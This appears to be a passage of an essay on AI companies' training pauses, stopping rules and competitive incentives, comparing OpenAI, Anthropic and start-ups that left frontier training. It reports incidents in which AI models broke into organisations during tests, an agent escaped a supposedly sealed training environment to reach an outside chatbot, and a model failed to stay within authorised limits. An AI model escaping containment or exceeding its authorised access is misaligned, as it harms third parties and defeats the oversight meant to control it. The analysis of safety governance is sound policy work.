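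OpenAI was following a written rule in this case. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Doubt was enough to trigger these precautions, whereas Anthropic's appendix requires clear or strong evidence about competitors before any delay begins.

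OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Rivals first learned of the two-week pause from the 18 August announcement, which describes it in the past tense, so it was probably over before they could respond.

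The same post contains a much smaller stopping rule with a deadline and a default action, neither of which appears in most company rules. When the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Anthropic also stopped some work. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during safety tests. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The appendix on competitors did not cover this situation, so Anthropic appears to have used its general freedom to pause.

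OpenAI's next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a supposedly sealed training environment reached an outside chatbot. KQED, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, ties the pause to different incidents and counts it as the second in three months. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and other work in which those models used tools. According to *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, on the Russian technology site The Geek, training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days at most, and OpenAI never established exactly how the agent had got out.

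On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Seven weeks later, OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it had held back. This is a delay of unknown length rather than an exit, because OpenAI has continued to develop and release other models.

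When OpenAI resumed training, it cut off its most advanced models from the open internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this will last until the company thinks its safeguards are adequate. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) adds that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy in October. Both companies are still training models, and there is no public evidence that either was responding to the other.

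### Could anyone outside check?

The public had to take OpenAI's word about its August pause. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports online comments asking what evidence would let users verify that OpenAI had met its own safety requirements. Some commenters suspected the pause was marketing, and one suggested that "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders could hardly tell the difference.

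OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take about 20 per cent of the computing power used for the work being monitored, and described great cost and delays to research. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and thought the pause would affect only later ones. Liu reports that investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. That pressure made a real slowdown more expensive, but it also gave OpenAI more reason to want a respectable explanation for a late model.

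The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Altman argued the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether the safety benefits of disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would justify the burden on a company doing it alone. According to InfoCom, he thought research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. OpenAI avoided some of that burden by giving its models a stored copy of web pages to train on.

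### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

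Evaluators could address the complaint that outsiders cannot verify a pause, if companies let them report their findings to rivals or the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms can sustain restraint only if they see each other's progress soon enough. But admitting an evaluator does not oblige a company to slow down, and an agreement among companies to limit their output might violate competition law. Without an agreed trigger for slowing down, an evaluator could report that a company was racing but not that it had broken a rule.

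By November, OpenAI was describing its own conduct as pacing. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI cited its training pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples, and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slowed releases. This differs from the joint pacing Amodei proposed, because OpenAI judges its own safety requirements and can change speed without consulting Anthropic.

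### Companies that gave up frontier training

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a personal chatbot, Pi, on its own models. On 7 March 2024 it released a model it described as close to GPT-4, then one of the strongest available. Twelve days later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's technology.

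Inflection turned to adapting AI for business customers. In November 2024 its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that it was no longer competing to build the next generation of models. The immediate cause was Microsoft's offer, but the underlying business was weak. Britain's competition authority, which cleared the deal, found that Pi had only a small share of chatbot users. The staff who left joined Microsoft's new consumer AI division, which released its own large language model in August 2025.

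Adept, which was developing software agents, changed course in June 2024, when its chief executive, David Luan, and some of his colleagues moved to Amazon, which also licensed Adept's technology. Adept's main stated reason was cost. It said its original plan would have required a great deal of attention to raising money for its large models, so it would instead build products on the models it already had. Amazon's offer made leaving easier.

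In August 2024, the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with part of their research team, and Google paid for a licence to the company's technology. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. Character.AI said it would make more use of other companies' models. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later told the *Financial Times* that training frontier models had become far too expensive for a start-up.

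None of these companies said it left because of danger or because it had lost a particular round to a rival. Their departures look more like the model with scrap values, in which a firm leaves when an offer exceeds the expected value of staying. But that model usually draws each firm's offer independently, so it would miss the clustering of these three departures within five months. Rising training costs affected every small developer at once, and a few large companies were looking for the same kind of researchers. Each departure also gave a larger competitor some of the smaller company's people and technology.

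### Which rules pass the four tests

The table applies the questions about trigger, visibility, reversibility and incentives to each case.

| Case | Trigger | Who can observe it | Can the company undo the stop? | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause | A careful rival probably within two years of AGI | OpenAI, by estimate; no named judge | Not specified | Weak unless far behind or content for a rival to succeed |
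| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | A dangerous capability without the required safeguards | Anthropic, through its own tests | Yes, once safeguards are ready | Weak, since Anthropic alone bore the cost |
| Anthropic's policy since then | A highly capable model, and either a lead or careful rivals | Anthropic judges both parts | Yes; losing the lead also ends the obligation | Stronger, because it asks for less |
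| OpenAI's pauses of July and August | Hugging Face break-in; possible Critical cyber capability | Break-in public, test results internal | Yes, mostly within weeks | Strong for short stops |
| Anthropic's pause in August | Break-ins during tests | Anthropic first, then the public | Yes, after several weeks | Strong for short stops |
| OpenAI's pause in September | A model's escape to the internet | OpenAI first, then the public | Yes, after 11 days at most | Strong for short stops |
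| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within authorised limits | OpenAI, through its own tests | Yes, with no public date | Fairly strong, since customers also want a model that obeys limits |
| Inflection, Adept and Character.AI | A buyer's offer and the cost of training | The company at first; the deal was then public | In principle, but key staff had left | Strong, because the offer beat staying |

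The short pauses did little to weaken the companies' competitive positions, partly because they were short. If a follower needs about twelve months to overtake a leader that has stopped, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a two-week pause uses up about 4 per cent of that time. The incidents also gave OpenAI and Anthropic selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose models break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, lost customers and closer regulation. These pauses are good evidence that companies will stop briefly after an embarrassing failure, but they are little evidence of whether a company would stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet materialised and would fall mainly on other people.

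OpenAI's Charter clause and Anthropic's earlier policy required much more, and a company with investors and active rivals would have had good reason to abandon either commitment when the time came to keep it. Both resemble a firm's announcement on the first day that it will never quit. Anthropic changed its policy before it had to carry out the costly pause, and OpenAI left its promise out of its newer principles before anyone had triggered it.

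A company can still make such a rule harder to escape by publishing changes to it, so that rivals can see when the promise weakens. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes. But its board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. A competitor deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint would have to consider how long the current version is likely to last.
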